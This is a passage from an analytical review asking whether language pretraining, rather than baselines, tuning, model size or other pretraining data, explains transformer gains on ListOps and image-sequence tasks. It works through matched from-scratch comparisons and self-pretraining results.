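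This makes it unlikely that some peculiarity of T5 produced the whole gain. But besides being pretrained, all four models have at least 110 million parameters, read the digits through embeddings learned from text, and were fine-tuned by the same group. Any of these could raise all four scores. Isolating the effect of pretraining would require comparing each model with the same model trained from scratch, and the researchers report no such run for T5, BART, BERT or GPT-2.

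The pretrained models' scores on ListOps also differ widely. GPT-2 scored 22 points below T5 and only 4 above the transformer trained from scratch. Ballout and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's left-to-right design, which they consider a poor fit for classification, especially when the model has to take in the whole sequence. GPT-2's near-best score on the images is some evidence against the general claim about classification. A result from Amos and colleagues also counts against the narrower claim about tasks that require the whole sequence. Their self-pretrained transformer scored 59.2% on ListOps after learning by left-to-right prediction, and 59.8% after learning to fill in hidden tokens from both sides.

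A left-to-right transformer can therefore do about as well on this task as one that sees everything. GPT-2's low score is unexplained, but it could be due to tuning or to how GPT-2's vocabulary splits the expressions. Whatever the cause, if text pretraining gave models hierarchical reasoning regardless of architecture, GPT-2 should have it too.

### Inside the 29.0%

The averages for models trained from scratch match the bottom row of Tay and colleagues' 2020 table. The table covers the plain transformer, a baseline whose attention reaches only nearby tokens, and nine designs that reduce the computation attention needs on long inputs.

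| LRA model, trained from scratch | ListOps | Images |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 36.4% | 42.4% |
| Local Attention | 15.8% | 41.5% |
| Sparse Transformer | 17.1% | 44.2% |
| Longformer | 35.6% | 42.2% |
| Linformer | 35.7% | 38.6% |
| Reformer | 37.3% | 38.1% |
| Sinkhorn Transformer | 33.7% | 41.2% |
| Synthesizer | 37.0% | 41.6% |
| BigBird | 36.1% | 40.8% |
| Linear Transformer | 16.1% | 42.3% |
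| Performer | 18.0% | 42.8% |
| Mean | 29.0% | 41.4% |

The four models that score 16% to 18% on ListOps lower the mean by seven points. All four restrict or approximate attention, so their scores don't seem to belong in a baseline for T5 or BERT, which use full attention. The plain transformer is the natural comparison. Averaging makes little difference to the image baseline because the image scores are close together.

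The ListOps comparison also mixes expression lengths, since the 58.7% comes from the shorter expressions. Ballout and colleagues justify this by noting that T5 gained only about one point when they shortened the input. That is a fair argument, but a limited one, because they report both lengths only for T5. They also list a from-scratch score of 39.5% for the shorter expressions, without saying which transformer it belongs to or who trained it. If that score is sound, it is a better comparison for the 58.7%.

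| Baseline for the pretrained average of 58.7% | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all eleven LRA models | 29.0% | 29.7 points |
| Mean of the seven higher-scoring models | 36.0% | 22.7 points |
| Best LRA model | 37.3% | 21.4 points |
| From-scratch transformer on short expressions | 39.5% | 19.2 points |

About a third of the average gain therefore comes from the choice of baseline. The remaining gap of 19 points is large, and for T5 alone it is about 26 points at either length. Whether pretraining explains that gap depends on how well the 2020 scores represent what a transformer can learn from the task alone.

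### How far the 2020 scores understate transformers

Tay and colleagues left out pretraining because, they wrote, earlier papers had often confused its benefits with those of a model's design. They also gave every model the same number of layers and vector lengths, because they considered a perfectly fair search for the best settings almost impossible. They warned that aggressive tuning could change both the best scores and the order of the models, and that their results were not "a final authoritative document". These choices make sense for ranking designs under equal conditions, but they don't yield the best score a transformer can reach without pretraining.

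Extra size can't account for much of the gain on ListOps. T5-Base has more than ten times as many parameters as the layers of the LRA transformer, but T5-Small scored 63.4% with the same vector length (512), number of attention heads (eight) and number of blocks (six) as the LRA model for ListOps. T5-Small does add a decoder and a large table of word embeddings.

The image models are a different matter. Tay and colleagues used three layers, with attention vectors of length 64 and feedforward networks of width 128. If the vectors passed between layers also have length 64, the parameters come to:

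```
attention     4 × 64 × 64                 =  16,384 per layer
feedforward   2 × 64 × 128                =  16,384 per layer
three layers  3 × 32,768                  =  98,304
embeddings    (1,024 positions + 256 brightness levels) × 64  =  81,920
```

That is about 180,000 parameters, not counting the small classifier at the end. T5-Base is more than a thousand times as large, and T5-Small more than three hundred times. A bigger network wouldn't necessarily have done better if trained from scratch, since Lu and colleagues found that a 12-layer transformer worked poorly on these images. But the comparison changes the model's size as well as its pretraining.

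The ListOps models also had little training, at 5,000 steps each. With batches of 32, the size that Tay and colleagues give for their text task, that would be 160,000 expressions, or fewer than two passes through the training set. *Towards Understanding Self-Pretraining for Sequence Classification* (Coser, Zollo and colleagues, 2026) trained the plain transformer from scratch for 100 passes. It reached 40.2% on ListOps and 49.9% on the images, which is only 4 and 7 points above the 2020 results and well below T5's. These are peak scores on held-out data, so they slightly overstate the model's accuracy.

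Coser and colleagues then froze the attention layers at their random starting values and trained everything else. ListOps accuracy stayed at 40%, and image accuracy rose from 50.3% to 53.5%, so training on the labels had apparently taught the attention layers almost nothing useful. The from-scratch transformer baseline scores badly partly because labels alone are a poor way to teach it where to attend. Starting weights with usable attention patterns, which text pretraining might provide, could therefore help whether or not they contain any reasoning.

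A better design also raises the scores of models trained from scratch. Amos and colleagues enlarged the transformer and gave it rotary position embeddings, which make attention depend on the distance between tokens. Without pretraining, it scored 47.9% on ListOps and 75.0% on the images. The image score is 13 points higher than the best pretrained model's score in the 2023 study.

### Later scores without language pretraining

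By 2023, other architectures had left the 2020 table far behind. S4, published in 2022, is a state-space model. It reads the input *u* one token at a time and keeps a running memory *x*, from which it computes an output *y*:

```
x_n = A x_(n−1) + B u_n
y_n = C x_n

y_n = C B u_n + C A B u_(n−1) + C A² B u_(n−2) + ...
```

The last line follows from substituting the first equation into itself. A token *k* places back affects the output through the factor *C Aᵏ B*. S4 initializes *A* so that this factor shrinks slowly as *k* grows, which lets distant tokens influence the output from the first training step. A transformer has to learn which distant tokens to attend to.

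Amos and colleagues collected the published scores of S4 and MEGA. Yu and Erichson (2025), in *Block-Biased Mamba for Long-Range Sequence Processing*, extended the comparison to later state-space models and added their own, B2S6. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Converting Transformers into DGNNs Form*, introduced Converter, which replaces attention with another way of mixing tokens, and followed the original LRA settings.

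| Model | Year | ListOps | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4 | 2022 | 59.6% | 88.7% |
| S5 | 2022 | 62.2% | 88.0% |
| MEGA | 2022 | 63.1% | 90.4% |
| Mamba | 2023 | 38.0% | 69.8% |
| S7 | 2024 | 63.8% | 61.1% |
| Converter | 2025 | 60.4% | 61.0% |
| B2S6 | 2025 | 63.9% | 88.8% |
| T5-Base, pretrained on text | 2023 | 64.2% | 58.5% |

On the image tasks, models trained from scratch had already outscored the pretrained models before the pretrained results were published. S4 and MEGA beat T5 by 30 points or more, and every from-scratch model in this table scores higher than T5. Progress since then has been slow, and in 2025 B2S6 scored about the same as S4.

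On ListOps, T5 scores about the same as the best models trained from scratch. It leads B2S6 by 0.3 points and MEGA by 1.1, but the standard error of a score near 64% on 2,000 test expressions is about 1.1 points. S4's 59.6% exceeds the pretrained average of 58.7%, even though that average comes from shorter expressions.

S4 isn't a transformer, and the 2023 study's claim was about what pretraining does for transformers, so S4's score can't show how T5 would have done without pretraining. But the study also treats the size of the scores as a sign of general reasoning. If T5's 58.5% on the images showed that it had learned from language to relate pixels, S4's 88.7% would have to show more of the same ability in a model that was not trained on language.

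The newer papers also show that a design choice can shift accuracy by as much as the 2023 gains. Zhang and colleagues tried several ways of giving Converter the order of the tokens. With a learned table of positions, it scored 39.8% on ListOps and 48.4% on the images. With a small recurrent network instead, it scored 60.4% and 61.0%, close to the averages of the four pretrained models on both tasks. The recurrent network does more than number the tokens, because it reads the sequence in order and can carry information forward. In one configuration that Yu and Erichson tested, switching B2S6 from complex to real-valued parameters cut image accuracy from 87% to 54%.

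A network can do surprisingly well on ListOps even if it ignores the brackets when grouping tokens. *Recursion in Recursion (2023)* includes a model that merges neighbouring tokens in pairs, then merges the results the same way until one vector remains. The model receives the brackets as ordinary tokens, but they don't affect what it merges. Trained from scratch on the LRA data, it scored 55.2%, about one point above the frozen T5-Small.

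Models that can adapt their structure to the expression do even better with suitable training data. Adding the original, shorter ListOps expressions to the training set raised one such model in *Recursion in Recursion* from 59.5% to 70.4% on the LRA test. Ordered Memory, a recurrent network with a stack-like memory, reached 80.1% after training from scratch only on expressions of at most 100 tokens with no more than five inputs per operation. That is 16 points above T5 and also above the 77.5% that a model could reach by solving every MAX, MIN and MED and guessing on sums.

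## Comparisons of the same model with and without language pretraining

In 2021, Rothermel and colleagues ran the comparison that the 2023 study lacked, using GPT-2 instead of T5. They trained GPT-2 on ListOps and on pixel sequences, starting either from random weights or from weights pretrained on text, and tuned the learning rate separately for each starting point. Pretraining raised accuracy on the pixel sequences by about six percentage points but made no measurable difference on ListOps.

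### A learning rate for each starting point

A matched comparison changes only the starting weights, so any difference in accuracy beyond the usual variation between runs comes from pretraining.

The learning rate is the one setting that shouldn't be the same. In the simplest kind of training, each step changes a weight *w* as follows:

```
w_new = w_old − η · g
```

Here *g* is the gradient, which measures how the error changes with *w*, and η is the learning rate. A pretrained model starts with weights that may already be useful, and large steps can wreck them before the model has learned anything about the new task. A random model has nothing to lose, but steps that are too small may leave it half trained when the budget runs out. The best η can therefore differ between the two. Some invented accuracies show how much this matters:

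| Learning rate | Pretrained | Random | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 60% | 50% | +10 points |
| 0.001 | 40% | 55% | −15 points |

A researcher who tries only one rate could conclude that pretraining helps a lot or that it does serious harm. Judging each model at its own best rate gives a gain of 5 points:

```
gain = max over η of A(text, η) − max over η of A(random, η)
```

The researcher has to try the same range of learning rates on the models with and without language pretraining, and pick the best rate using validation data. Picking the highest of many test scores would make both models look better than they are.

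### GPT-2 on four tasks

Rothermel and colleagues used the 12-layer GPT-2 on four of Lu and colleagues' tasks, after fixing the faulty ListOps input. For each setting, they tried logarithmically spaced learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.01, with three random seeds. On ListOps and the pixel sequences, they trained for 300,000 steps in batches of eight, or about 25 passes through the ListOps training set and 60 through the images. They used validation accuracy to choose the learning rate and when to stop training, whereas Lu and colleagues' released code had no validation set.

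The table gives mean test accuracies, with the standard error over the three seeds.

| Setting | ListOps | MNIST | CIFAR-10 in patches | Pixel-sequence CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, random weights | 38.9 ± 0.3% | 98.0 ± 0.0% | 61.8 ± 0.2% | 44.2 ± 0.3% |
| Frozen, pretrained | 46.1 ± 0.3% | 98.5 ± 0.1% | 66.3 ± 0.0% | 54.7 ± 1.4% |
| Fully trained from random weights | 57.6 ± 0.8% | 98.7 ± 0.0% | 77.8 ± 0.2% | 62.0 ± 0.7% |
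| Fully trained from pretrained weights | 56.3 ± 0.9% | 99.0 ± 0.0% | 77.7 ± 0.1% | 67.8 ± 0.3% |

When all parameters were trained, the pretrained GPT-2 scored 1.3 points lower on ListOps than the randomly initialized one. The standard error of that difference is about 1.2 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With three seeds per setting, the 95% interval runs from roughly −4.6 to +2.0 points, so any gain from pretraining this model is far smaller than the 27 points reported for T5.

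On the pixel sequences, the gain is 5.8 points, well outside the error. (The paper's text gives the lead as 4.8%, but its table gives 67.8% and 62.0%.) Pretraining made no difference on patches, where similar pictures are split into 64 tokens instead of 1,024. If GPT-2 had learned from text how to relate parts of a picture in two dimensions, one might expect pretraining to help on patches too.

These results also allow the split between pretraining and everything else that published baselines don't. Starting from the plain transformer in the 2020 LRA table:

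| | ListOps | Pixel sequences |
|---|---|---|
| LRA transformer, from scratch | 36.4% | 42.4% |
| GPT-2, from scratch | 57.6% | 62.0% |
| GPT-2, pretrained | 56.3% | 67.8% |
| Change due to everything except pretraining | +21.2 points | +19.6 points |
| Change due to pretraining | −1.3 points | +5.8 points |

Compared with the LRA table, the pretrained GPT-2 gains 20 points on ListOps and 25 on images. Pretraining accounts for none of the ListOps gain and less than a quarter of the image gain. The rest comes from some mixture of model size, longer training, tuning and input format.

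GPT-2's from-scratch scores are also close to the averages Ballout and colleagues later reported for their four pretrained models, which were 58.7% on shortened ListOps expressions and about 60% on the images. Their pretrained GPT-2 scored only 43.2% on ListOps, so the tuning or the input probably caused the low score, rather than the left-to-right design they blamed.

### What the frozen models add

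With the main layers frozen, pretraining improved accuracy on every task, by 7.2 points on ListOps, 0.5 on MNIST, 4.5 on patches and 10.5 on the pixel sequences. This is evidence that attention and feedforward weights learned from text are more useful on other data than random ones. On ListOps, the frozen random model scored 38.9%, barely above the 36% a model can get by using only the outermost operation, while the frozen pretrained model scored clearly above that level.

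The convolutional network with a reach of 12 tokens, which Miralles-González and colleagues trained from scratch, scored 45.2% on ListOps, almost the same as the frozen pretrained GPT-2. A score of 46% therefore doesn't require attention that follows the brackets. The fully trained random GPT-2 beat the frozen pretrained one by 11.5 points, so a random GPT-2 can learn something from the solved expressions that is at least as useful for ListOps as whatever the text-trained layers contribute.

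### How one learning rate reversed the ranking

In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a frozen GPT-2 outperformed a fully trained one at a single learning rate, 0.001. Rothermel and colleagues found that this rate is just below the point where the accuracy of fully trained models drops steeply, and that frozen models were much less affected by this rate.

| Pretrained GPT-2 | Lu and colleagues, fixed rate | Rothermel and colleagues, best rate |
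|---|---|---|
| Pixel sequences, frozen | 38.6% | 54.7% |
| Pixel sequences, fully trained | 21.0% | 67.8% |
| ListOps, frozen | 38.4% | 46.1% |
| ListOps, fully trained | 35.8% | 56.3% |

On the pixel sequences, full training went from 18 points behind freezing to 13 points ahead. The ListOps rows reflect two changes at once, because the repaired input also made the task solvable. But the input stays the same throughout the sweep, and there any learning rate below 0.001 would have put the fully trained models ahead on both the pixel sequences and ListOps.

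In *A Closer Look at Cross-modal Transfer of Pretrained Transformers*, a poster on the same experiments, Rothermel, Li and colleagues add that the best learning rates were generally much lower for fully trained models than for frozen ones. The original ranking therefore compared a frozen model at a tolerable learning rate with a fully trained model at a bad one and with a different transformer that another group had tuned.

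With tuning, training from scratch beats the frozen pretrained model on all four tasks, by 0.2 points on MNIST and by 7 to 12 points on the others. Pretrained frozen layers still beat random frozen layers, as Lu and colleagues observed.

### What pretraining changed during training

Rothermel and colleagues also recorded each run's final accuracy on the training data and how many steps each model needed to match the frozen pretrained model's best score, which was 46.1% on ListOps and 54.7% on the pixel sequences.

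| Fully trained GPT-2 | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Steps to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps, random start | 58.1% | 57.5% | 100,000 |
| ListOps, pretrained start | 57.8% | 55.7% | 190,000 |
| Pixel sequences, random start | 74.1% | 61.7% | 180,000 |
| Pixel sequences, pretrained start | 91.0% | 67.0% | 53,000 |

In these runs, pretraining increased overfitting on the pictures, doubling the gap between training and test accuracy from 12 points to 24. The pretrained model still did better on new pictures because it learned the training pictures much more completely, and it reached the target in less than a third of the steps.

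On ListOps, the pretrained model took almost twice as many training steps as the randomly initialized one. If it had already known how to evaluate nested structure, it should have needed fewer. The step counts are only a rough guide, because the researchers chose each learning rate for final accuracy rather than speed.

Model size doesn't seem to explain the image gain. DistilGPT2, a 6-layer version of GPT-2, went from 59.7% to 65.5% on the pixel sequences with pretraining, also a gain of 5.8 points. Rothermel and colleagues don't report ListOps scores for DistilGPT2. They leave open which properties of a task determine whether pretraining helps.

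### Pythia on the Long Range Arena

Amos and colleagues ran a similar comparison in 2023 as a side experiment in their work on self-pretraining. They trained Pythia 70M, a left-to-right language model with 70 million parameters, on the LRA tasks, starting either from its pretrained weights or from random ones. To follow the benchmark's rules, they replaced its vocabulary with single characters and pixels, so the model had to learn new input symbols.

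| Task | Pythia, random start | Pythia, pretrained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ListOps | 41.2% | 43.1% | 1.9 points |
| Pixel-sequence CIFAR-10 | 52.6% | 67.4% | 14.9 points |
| Text (film reviews, positive or negative) | 69.3% | 83.4% | 14.1 points |
| Retrieval (are two papers related?) | 76.5% | 84.3% | 7.8 points |
| Pathfinder (does a line connect two dots?) | 74.3% | 80.1% | 5.7 points |
| Mean of the five | 62.8% | 71.6% | 8.9 points |

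They list no score for either version on Path-X, a Pathfinder task with 16,384 pixels, which they mark as computationally infeasible.

ListOps again shows the smallest gain, at 1.9 points. With 2,000 test expressions, sampling error alone gives the difference between two accuracies a standard error of about 1.6 points, so this gain is not firm evidence of any effect. The agreement with GPT-2 is more convincing because the two from-scratch baselines are far apart, at 41.2% and 57.6%, and pretraining improved little on either.

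Pretraining helped Pythia as much on images as on film reviews. This comparison understates what pretraining can do for text, because Pythia read the reviews one character at a time through newly learned symbols and couldn't look up words it already knew. Still, the equal gains look more like the result of a generally good starting point than of knowledge of language carried over to pictures.

Pythia's image gain is also more than twice GPT-2's, and tuning may be part of the reason. Amos and colleagues searched a small grid of learning rates and batch sizes, and list one set of best values for Pythia, with none specific to the random start. The random Pythia scored 52.6%, well below the random GPT-2's 62.0% and the 75.0% that the same researchers got by training a transformer of about 3 million parameters from scratch. That smaller transformer also beat the pretrained Pythia. A better-tuned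 random Pythia might have closed some of the gap.

They write that pretrained Pythia generally lags behind that smaller transformer, which they attribute to the new symbols and to the difference between text and the tasks. In their table, however, Pythia is behind on ListOps and the images but ahead by 2 to 4 points on film reviews, retrieval and Pathfinder.

### Nineteen small tasks

The best evidence that text pretraining helps with symbolic tasks comes from Madasu and Srivastava's *What do Large Language Models Learn beyond Language?* (2022). They built 19 artificial classification tasks, such as finding the median of a list, recognizing palindromes, and checking whether two strings are anagrams. Each task had up to 10,000 training examples. They trained two sizes of BERT, as well as the related transformer DeBERTa and the older recurrent model ELMo, starting each from pretrained weights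 in some runs and random weights in others. Both versions of each model used the same tokenization, and the reported scores are averages of five or ten runs.

Pretrained models did better overall and usually needed fewer examples. On palindromes and anagrams, randomly initialized models failed completely even with all 10,000 examples. But on the two tasks that involved recognizing string patterns, they also eventually reached the best possible score. On some simple tasks, such as finding the most common number in a list, they did better than the pretrained models when there were few examples.

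The significance tests show the same unevenness. At the 0.05 threshold, the versions with and without pretraining differ on 9 of the 19 tasks for the standard 12-layer BERT and for DeBERTa, on 14 for the larger BERT, and on 17 for ELMo. The task closest to ListOps is finding the median, which is one of the four ListOps operations. Pretraining made a clear difference on that task for both BERTs but not for DeBERTa.

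Madasu and Srivastava tested whether their random models were too big for such small training sets. On six of the tasks, they tried random transformers with 4, 11, 29 and 42 million parameters in addition to the original 110 million. The middle sizes did better than the largest and the smallest, but remained well below the pretrained model. A mismatch between model size and data therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap. However, they say they can't definitively rule out a regularization effect, in which pretraining only keeps a large model from overfitting its few examples.

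The study describes no learning-rate sweep, and the random models seem to have needed one. The random BERT's average over six tasks was 64% with 7,000 training examples, 59% with 8,000 and with 9,000, and 64% again with 10,000. More examples shouldn't make a model worse, so some of the runs probably failed to train properly. The random DeBERTa, which has the same number of layers and the same vector length, reached 78%. Part of the gain from pretraining in this study may therefore be due to random models that failed to train properly.

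Pretraining helped most on palindromes, anagrams and two similar tasks, which Madasu and Srivastava note require comparing characters in different places. Most random transformers eventually solved the string tasks that don't require such comparisons. Attention performs this kind of comparison, and text offers plenty of practice at it because names and phrases recur.

*Borrowed Geometry* (2026) froze six layers of Gemma 4 31B, a large language model from Google, and trained only a small interface of 113,000 parameters around them. On associative recall, where a model sees pairs of items and then has to supply the partner of one of them, the frozen layers got 5% of the output bits wrong on the longest version. A 2-layer transformer trained from scratch got 44% wrong, close to the 50% expected by chance. But the small transformer matched or beat Gemma in part of the tested range on copying,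 nested brackets of two kinds, and a task with cellular automata (simple rules that update a row of cells). The comparison is loose because the two models differ in architecture and only two learning rates were tried for the small one. The bracket result is still informative, because knowledge of nesting should have helped on that task.

### Language models on images and time series since 2025

In newer tests of transfer to images, researchers cut pictures into patches and train the input layer from scratch, so any benefit must come from the later layers. Gupta, Sundaram and colleagues (*Better Together*, 2025) copied BERT's layers into an image transformer and trained it on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. It did better than the same transformer with random weights, both when the layers were frozen and when everything was trained. They attribute the improvement to the semantic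 knowledge of language models.

In *Language-Pretraining-Induced Bias*, Luo and Shen (2026) compared GPT-2 with and without language pretraining, and did the same for Llama 3.2-1B, a Meta model with about a billion parameters.

| Test accuracy | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, random start | 86.0% | 58.0% | 66.5% |
| GPT-2, pretrained | 87.1% | 60.4% | 68.8% |
| Llama 3.2-1B, random start | 79.7% | 49.3% | 64.0% |
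| Llama 3.2-1B, pretrained | 89.4% | 64.7% | 67.7% |

GPT-2 gains 1 to 2 points from pretraining, close to the 2021 tie on patches. Llama gains almost 10 points on CIFAR-10, but its random version did worse than the smaller random GPT-2, which the pretrained Llama beats by 3.4 points. Luo and Shen used a learning rate of 0.001 for both the pretrained and random versions, the same value that had misled Lu and colleagues. They varied the rate to test their own training method, not to find the best setting for each version, so Llama's true gain could be smaller or larger than the gain in the table.

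Another experiment by the same researchers gives better evidence about the cause. They gave every CIFAR-10 training picture a random label, so a model could learn the labels only by memorizing them. The randomly initialized GPT-2 learned 34.2% of the labels, and the pretrained one learned 93.9%. With Qwen3 models of 8 and 14 billion parameters, pretraining raised the share learned by 2 to 9 percentage points across three image collections.

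Neither reasoning nor knowledge of what pictures mean can predict a random label, so pretraining must have made the network easier to train in some more basic way. Luo and Shen call it a powerful regularizer, but a regularizer would normally make memorizing harder. Their result looks more like the pixel-sequence runs of 2021, where the pretrained GPT-2 also fitted its training pictures far more completely. Their result doesn't prove that the gains with correct labels have the same cause, but it weakens the case that those gains come from semantic knowledge.

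Forecasting experiments help explain how such an advantage can arise. In *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold*, Roger, Legate and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-0.6B to predict the next values in series of measurements. With all parameters trained, the randomly initialized version needed 6.8 times as many steps as the pretrained one to reach the same error. The researchers then compared the gradients from 32 individual series. In the pretrained model, the gradients pointed in similar directions from the first step, so an update that helped with one series tended to help with the others. In the randomly initialized model, the gradients showed almost no agreement until somewhere between steps 64 and 256, and the error did not begin to fall until then.

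Roger and colleagues conclude that pretraining gives the model a useful arrangement of its internal vectors, not an understanding of what the time series mean. They also call the earlier evidence on forecasting contradictory. Some groups found little benefit from language pretraining and credited the transformer design or the tokenization, while others found large gains when training data was scarce or differed from the test data.

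### The gap around T5 and BERT

Both ListOps comparisons used left-to-right models that had to learn new input symbols. Ballout and colleagues got their highest ListOps scores with T5 and BERT, using embeddings learned from text. Nobody seems to have published a matched ListOps test of either model, so the results for GPT-2 and Pythia don't directly refute the claim about T5.

Matched tests of T5 on other tasks give only a rough idea of what to expect. In *Do Deep Neural Networks Capture Compositionality in Arithmetic Reasoning?* (2023), a T5 with random weights failed to learn the most basic arithmetic operations. The researchers say this holds at least for the training settings they used. That is a serious reservation after the experience with GPT-2, because a model that learns nothing at one setting may do well at another.

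*Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks* (2022) has more usable numbers, because the randomly initialized T5 did learn the tasks least like ordinary text. Pretraining raised its score from 57.6 to 61.2 on translating between programming languages and from 39.0 to 43.5 on retrosynthesis, working out the ingredients of a chemical reaction from its product. On SQuAD, a reading comprehension test, it raised the score from 16.0 to 77.4. Pretraining can clearly help T5 outside natural language, but only by about 4 points on these tasks, a small fraction of the gain on text.

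T5 scored 64.2% on ListOps, about 7 points higher than GPT-2 trained from random weights. The gap could come from text pretraining, from the embeddings, or from T5's encoder, which can attend to the whole expression at once. Training T5 on ListOps from random weights, with its own learning-rate sweep, would show how much of the gap is due to pretraining.

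## Comparisons between kinds of pretraining data

Pretraining on text helped GPT-2 and Pythia with pixel sequences, but other data might have helped as much. If a network gains as much from pretraining on bit strings, brackets or the task's own unlabelled inputs, the gain from text is not evidence of knowledge that comes from language.

Researchers have tried all of these, and their results can be explained in different ways. During pretraining, the model could learn a skill that the new task also needs, such as keeping track of nested brackets. It could learn attention patterns that are useful for many tasks, such as attending to the neighbouring token or to an earlier copy of the same token. Or pretraining could simply make optimization easier, by giving the weights a size and arrangement that are a good starting point for training.

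### Four frozen models

Lu and colleagues compared their frozen GPT-2 with three other frozen transformers. One had GPT-2's default random weights. Another had learned the bit memory exercise, in which a model restores missing bits. The third was a vision transformer trained to classify photographs. Each of its tokens can attend to the whole image, so it isn't an exact match for GPT-2. In a separate test, they drew random weights that had the same mean and spread as the pretrained GPT-2's weights in each layer.

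| Frozen weights | ListOps | Pixel-sequence CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 in patches | MNIST | Protein folds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from text | 38.4% | 38.6% | 68.2% | 98.0% | 12.7% |
| Learned from photographs | 37.4% | 43.0% | 72.5% | 97.8% | 7.5% |
| Learned from bit memory | 35.4% | 36.7% | 62.6% | 97.8% | 7.8% |
| Random, default spread | 34.3% | 36.1% | 61.7% | 91.7% | 9.3% |
| Random, spread copied from GPT-2 | 37.4% | 33.1% | 56.5% | 97.2% | 11.0% |

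Pretraining on text gives the highest ListOps score, but its lead over photographs is only one point, less than the standard error of about 1.5 points for such a difference with 2,000 test expressions. All the ListOps scores are within about two and a half points of the 36% that a model can get by guessing from the outermost operation. On both versions of CIFAR-10, pretraining on photographs scores more than four points higher than pretraining on text. The case for text is strongest on protein folds, where the other two kinds of pretraining did worse than default random weights. Lu and colleagues suggest that proteins resemble language because they consist of discrete units with a kind of grammar.

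Tuning might change the order of the models. In the learning-rate sweep by Rothermel and colleagues, even the frozen random GPT-2 did better on the pixel sequences than any model in this table.

Another experiment in the same paper shows more clearly what text pretraining contributed on ListOps. Lu and colleagues kept only the first few layers of GPT-2 and trained just the output layer and the layer norms. With two layers, the pretrained model scored 36% and the randomly initialized one 16%. With six, they scored 38% and 35%.

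The two-layer scores are close to the two levels that guessing can reach on ListOps. To reach the higher level, attention has to carry the outermost operation from the start of the string to the last token. Two layers trained on text apparently do this, whereas random layers need more depth. Lu and colleagues describe the difference as faster mixing of tokens. This is a real benefit of pretraining, but it requires no arithmetic or understanding of nesting.

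### Copying only the spread of the weights

Training changes the typical size of the weights as well as their arrangement, and size alone can affect attention. If every entry in the query and key matrices doubles, each product *q · k* becomes four times as large, and attention concentrates more on the best-matching tokens. Copying only the mean and spread of GPT-2's weights preserves such effects but removes anything that depends on where a particular weight is in its matrix.

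The copied spread recovered 3.1 of the 4.1 points that text pretraining had added to the frozen model on ListOps, and 5.5 of 6.3 points on MNIST. But it did worse than the default random weights on both versions of CIFAR-10, and Lu and colleagues concluded that a simple change of initialization can't reproduce the benefits of language pretraining.

That conclusion is reasonable for the image tasks, although weights with a different spread may also need a different learning rate. On ListOps, the remaining one-point difference is too small to attribute to any particular cause.

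### Self-pretraining

Self-pretraining removes outside data altogether. Amos and colleagues proceeded in three steps:

1. They took the task's training inputs without the labels.
2. They hid 10% of the tokens in each ListOps expression, or half the pixels in each image, and trained a transformer to fill them in. In other runs the model predicted each next token instead.
3. They fine-tuned the resulting model on the labels, trying a small grid of learning rates and batch sizes.

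They first did this with the original LRA model sizes, then with larger transformers that used rotary position embeddings. The scores below are for filling in hidden tokens.

| Transformer | ListOps, from scratch | ListOps, self-pretrained | Images, from scratch | Images, self-pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRA size | 36.4% | 59.8% | 42.4% | 74.2% |
| Larger, with rotary embeddings | 47.9% | 61.5% | 75.0% | 86.0% |

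The gains of 23 and 32 points in the first row are overstated because the from-scratch scores come from the 2020 LRA table. Amos and colleagues kept the model sizes but did their own tuning and changed how the model combines its final vectors into an answer. Compared with the longer from-scratch runs by Coser and colleagues, the gains would be about 20 and 24 points. In the second row, which compares models that Amos and colleagues trained themselves, the gains are 14 and 11 points.

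Even the smaller ListOps gain is far larger than the gains from text pretraining in the matched comparisons, which were 1.9 points for Pythia and too small to measure for GPT-2. The models differ, so these results don't isolate the effect of pretraining on text rather than on the task's own inputs. They do show that a transformer with no natural-language data can gain more on ListOps than those two language models did.

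Self-pretraining takes extra computation, which could produce a gain by itself. To check this, Amos and colleagues fixed the total at 150 passes through the image training set and varied how many of them went to self-pretraining. The larger transformer scored 75.0% without self-pretraining and between 84.3% and 85.0% when self-pretraining took 20%, 40% or 60% of the passes. At least nine points of the 11-point gain therefore remain when total compute is the same. They ran the same check on film reviews but not on ListOps. For their from-scratch runs in general, they report that training had stopped improving the models, usually after the models had fitted the training data almost perfectly.

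### What hidden digits can teach

Learning to fill in hidden pixels helps with images because a hidden pixel usually resembles its neighbours. The benefit on ListOps is harder to explain, because its digits are random. A model can guess a hidden digit correctly at most one time in ten on average, and Amos and colleagues point out that context rarely reveals the missing token.

An expression also never contains the value of any of its lists, so self-pretraining can't teach the model what MAX or MED does. The model has to learn this from the labels. The ListOps gain is a clear case of pretraining that helps a model learn an ability without teaching it that ability directly.

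Pretraining could still have taught the model something about brackets:

```
[ MAX 2 [ MIN 4 7 ? 9 ]     the hidden token is a closing bracket
[ MAX 2 [ MIN 4 ? ] 9 ]     the hidden token is a digit
```

In the first line, two brackets open and only one closes, so the missing token must be a closing bracket. In the second line, the brackets already balance. A real expression has at least 500 tokens, about 50 of them hidden, so the balance shows only how many brackets are missing, not where they belong. The limit of ten inputs per list helps place them. To do well, a model has to keep some track of where lists begin and end, which also helps in solving the expressions.

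A simpler possibility is that the model learned to look at nearby tokens. For instance, a hidden token right after an opening bracket must be an operation. A built-in preference for nearby tokens helped Zimerman and Wolf's transformer on ListOps. Attention may also learn from filling in hidden tokens what it did not learn from the labels in the runs by Coser and colleagues.

Both explanations are guesses, because Amos and colleagues didn't investigate what their ListOps models had learned. They did examine a state-space model self-pretrained on 128-by-128-pixel images for another LRA task. One pixel's influence on another peaked at distances matching the image width, so the model had learned the two-dimensional layout from unlabelled pixels alone.

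### A designed start instead of pretraining

If pretraining mainly provides good starting weights, a researcher should be able to set some of those weights by hand. Amos and colleagues tested something close to this with a diagonal linear recurrent network, a simplified relative of S4. They initialized it with either random weights or weights designed, like S4's, for long-range influence.

| Diagonal linear network | ListOps | Images |
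|---|---|---|
| Random start | 39.6% | 56.7% |
| Random start, self-pretrained | 56.8% | 81.8% |
| Designed start | 57.5% | 79.8% |
| Designed start, self-pretrained | 60.5% | 87.1% |

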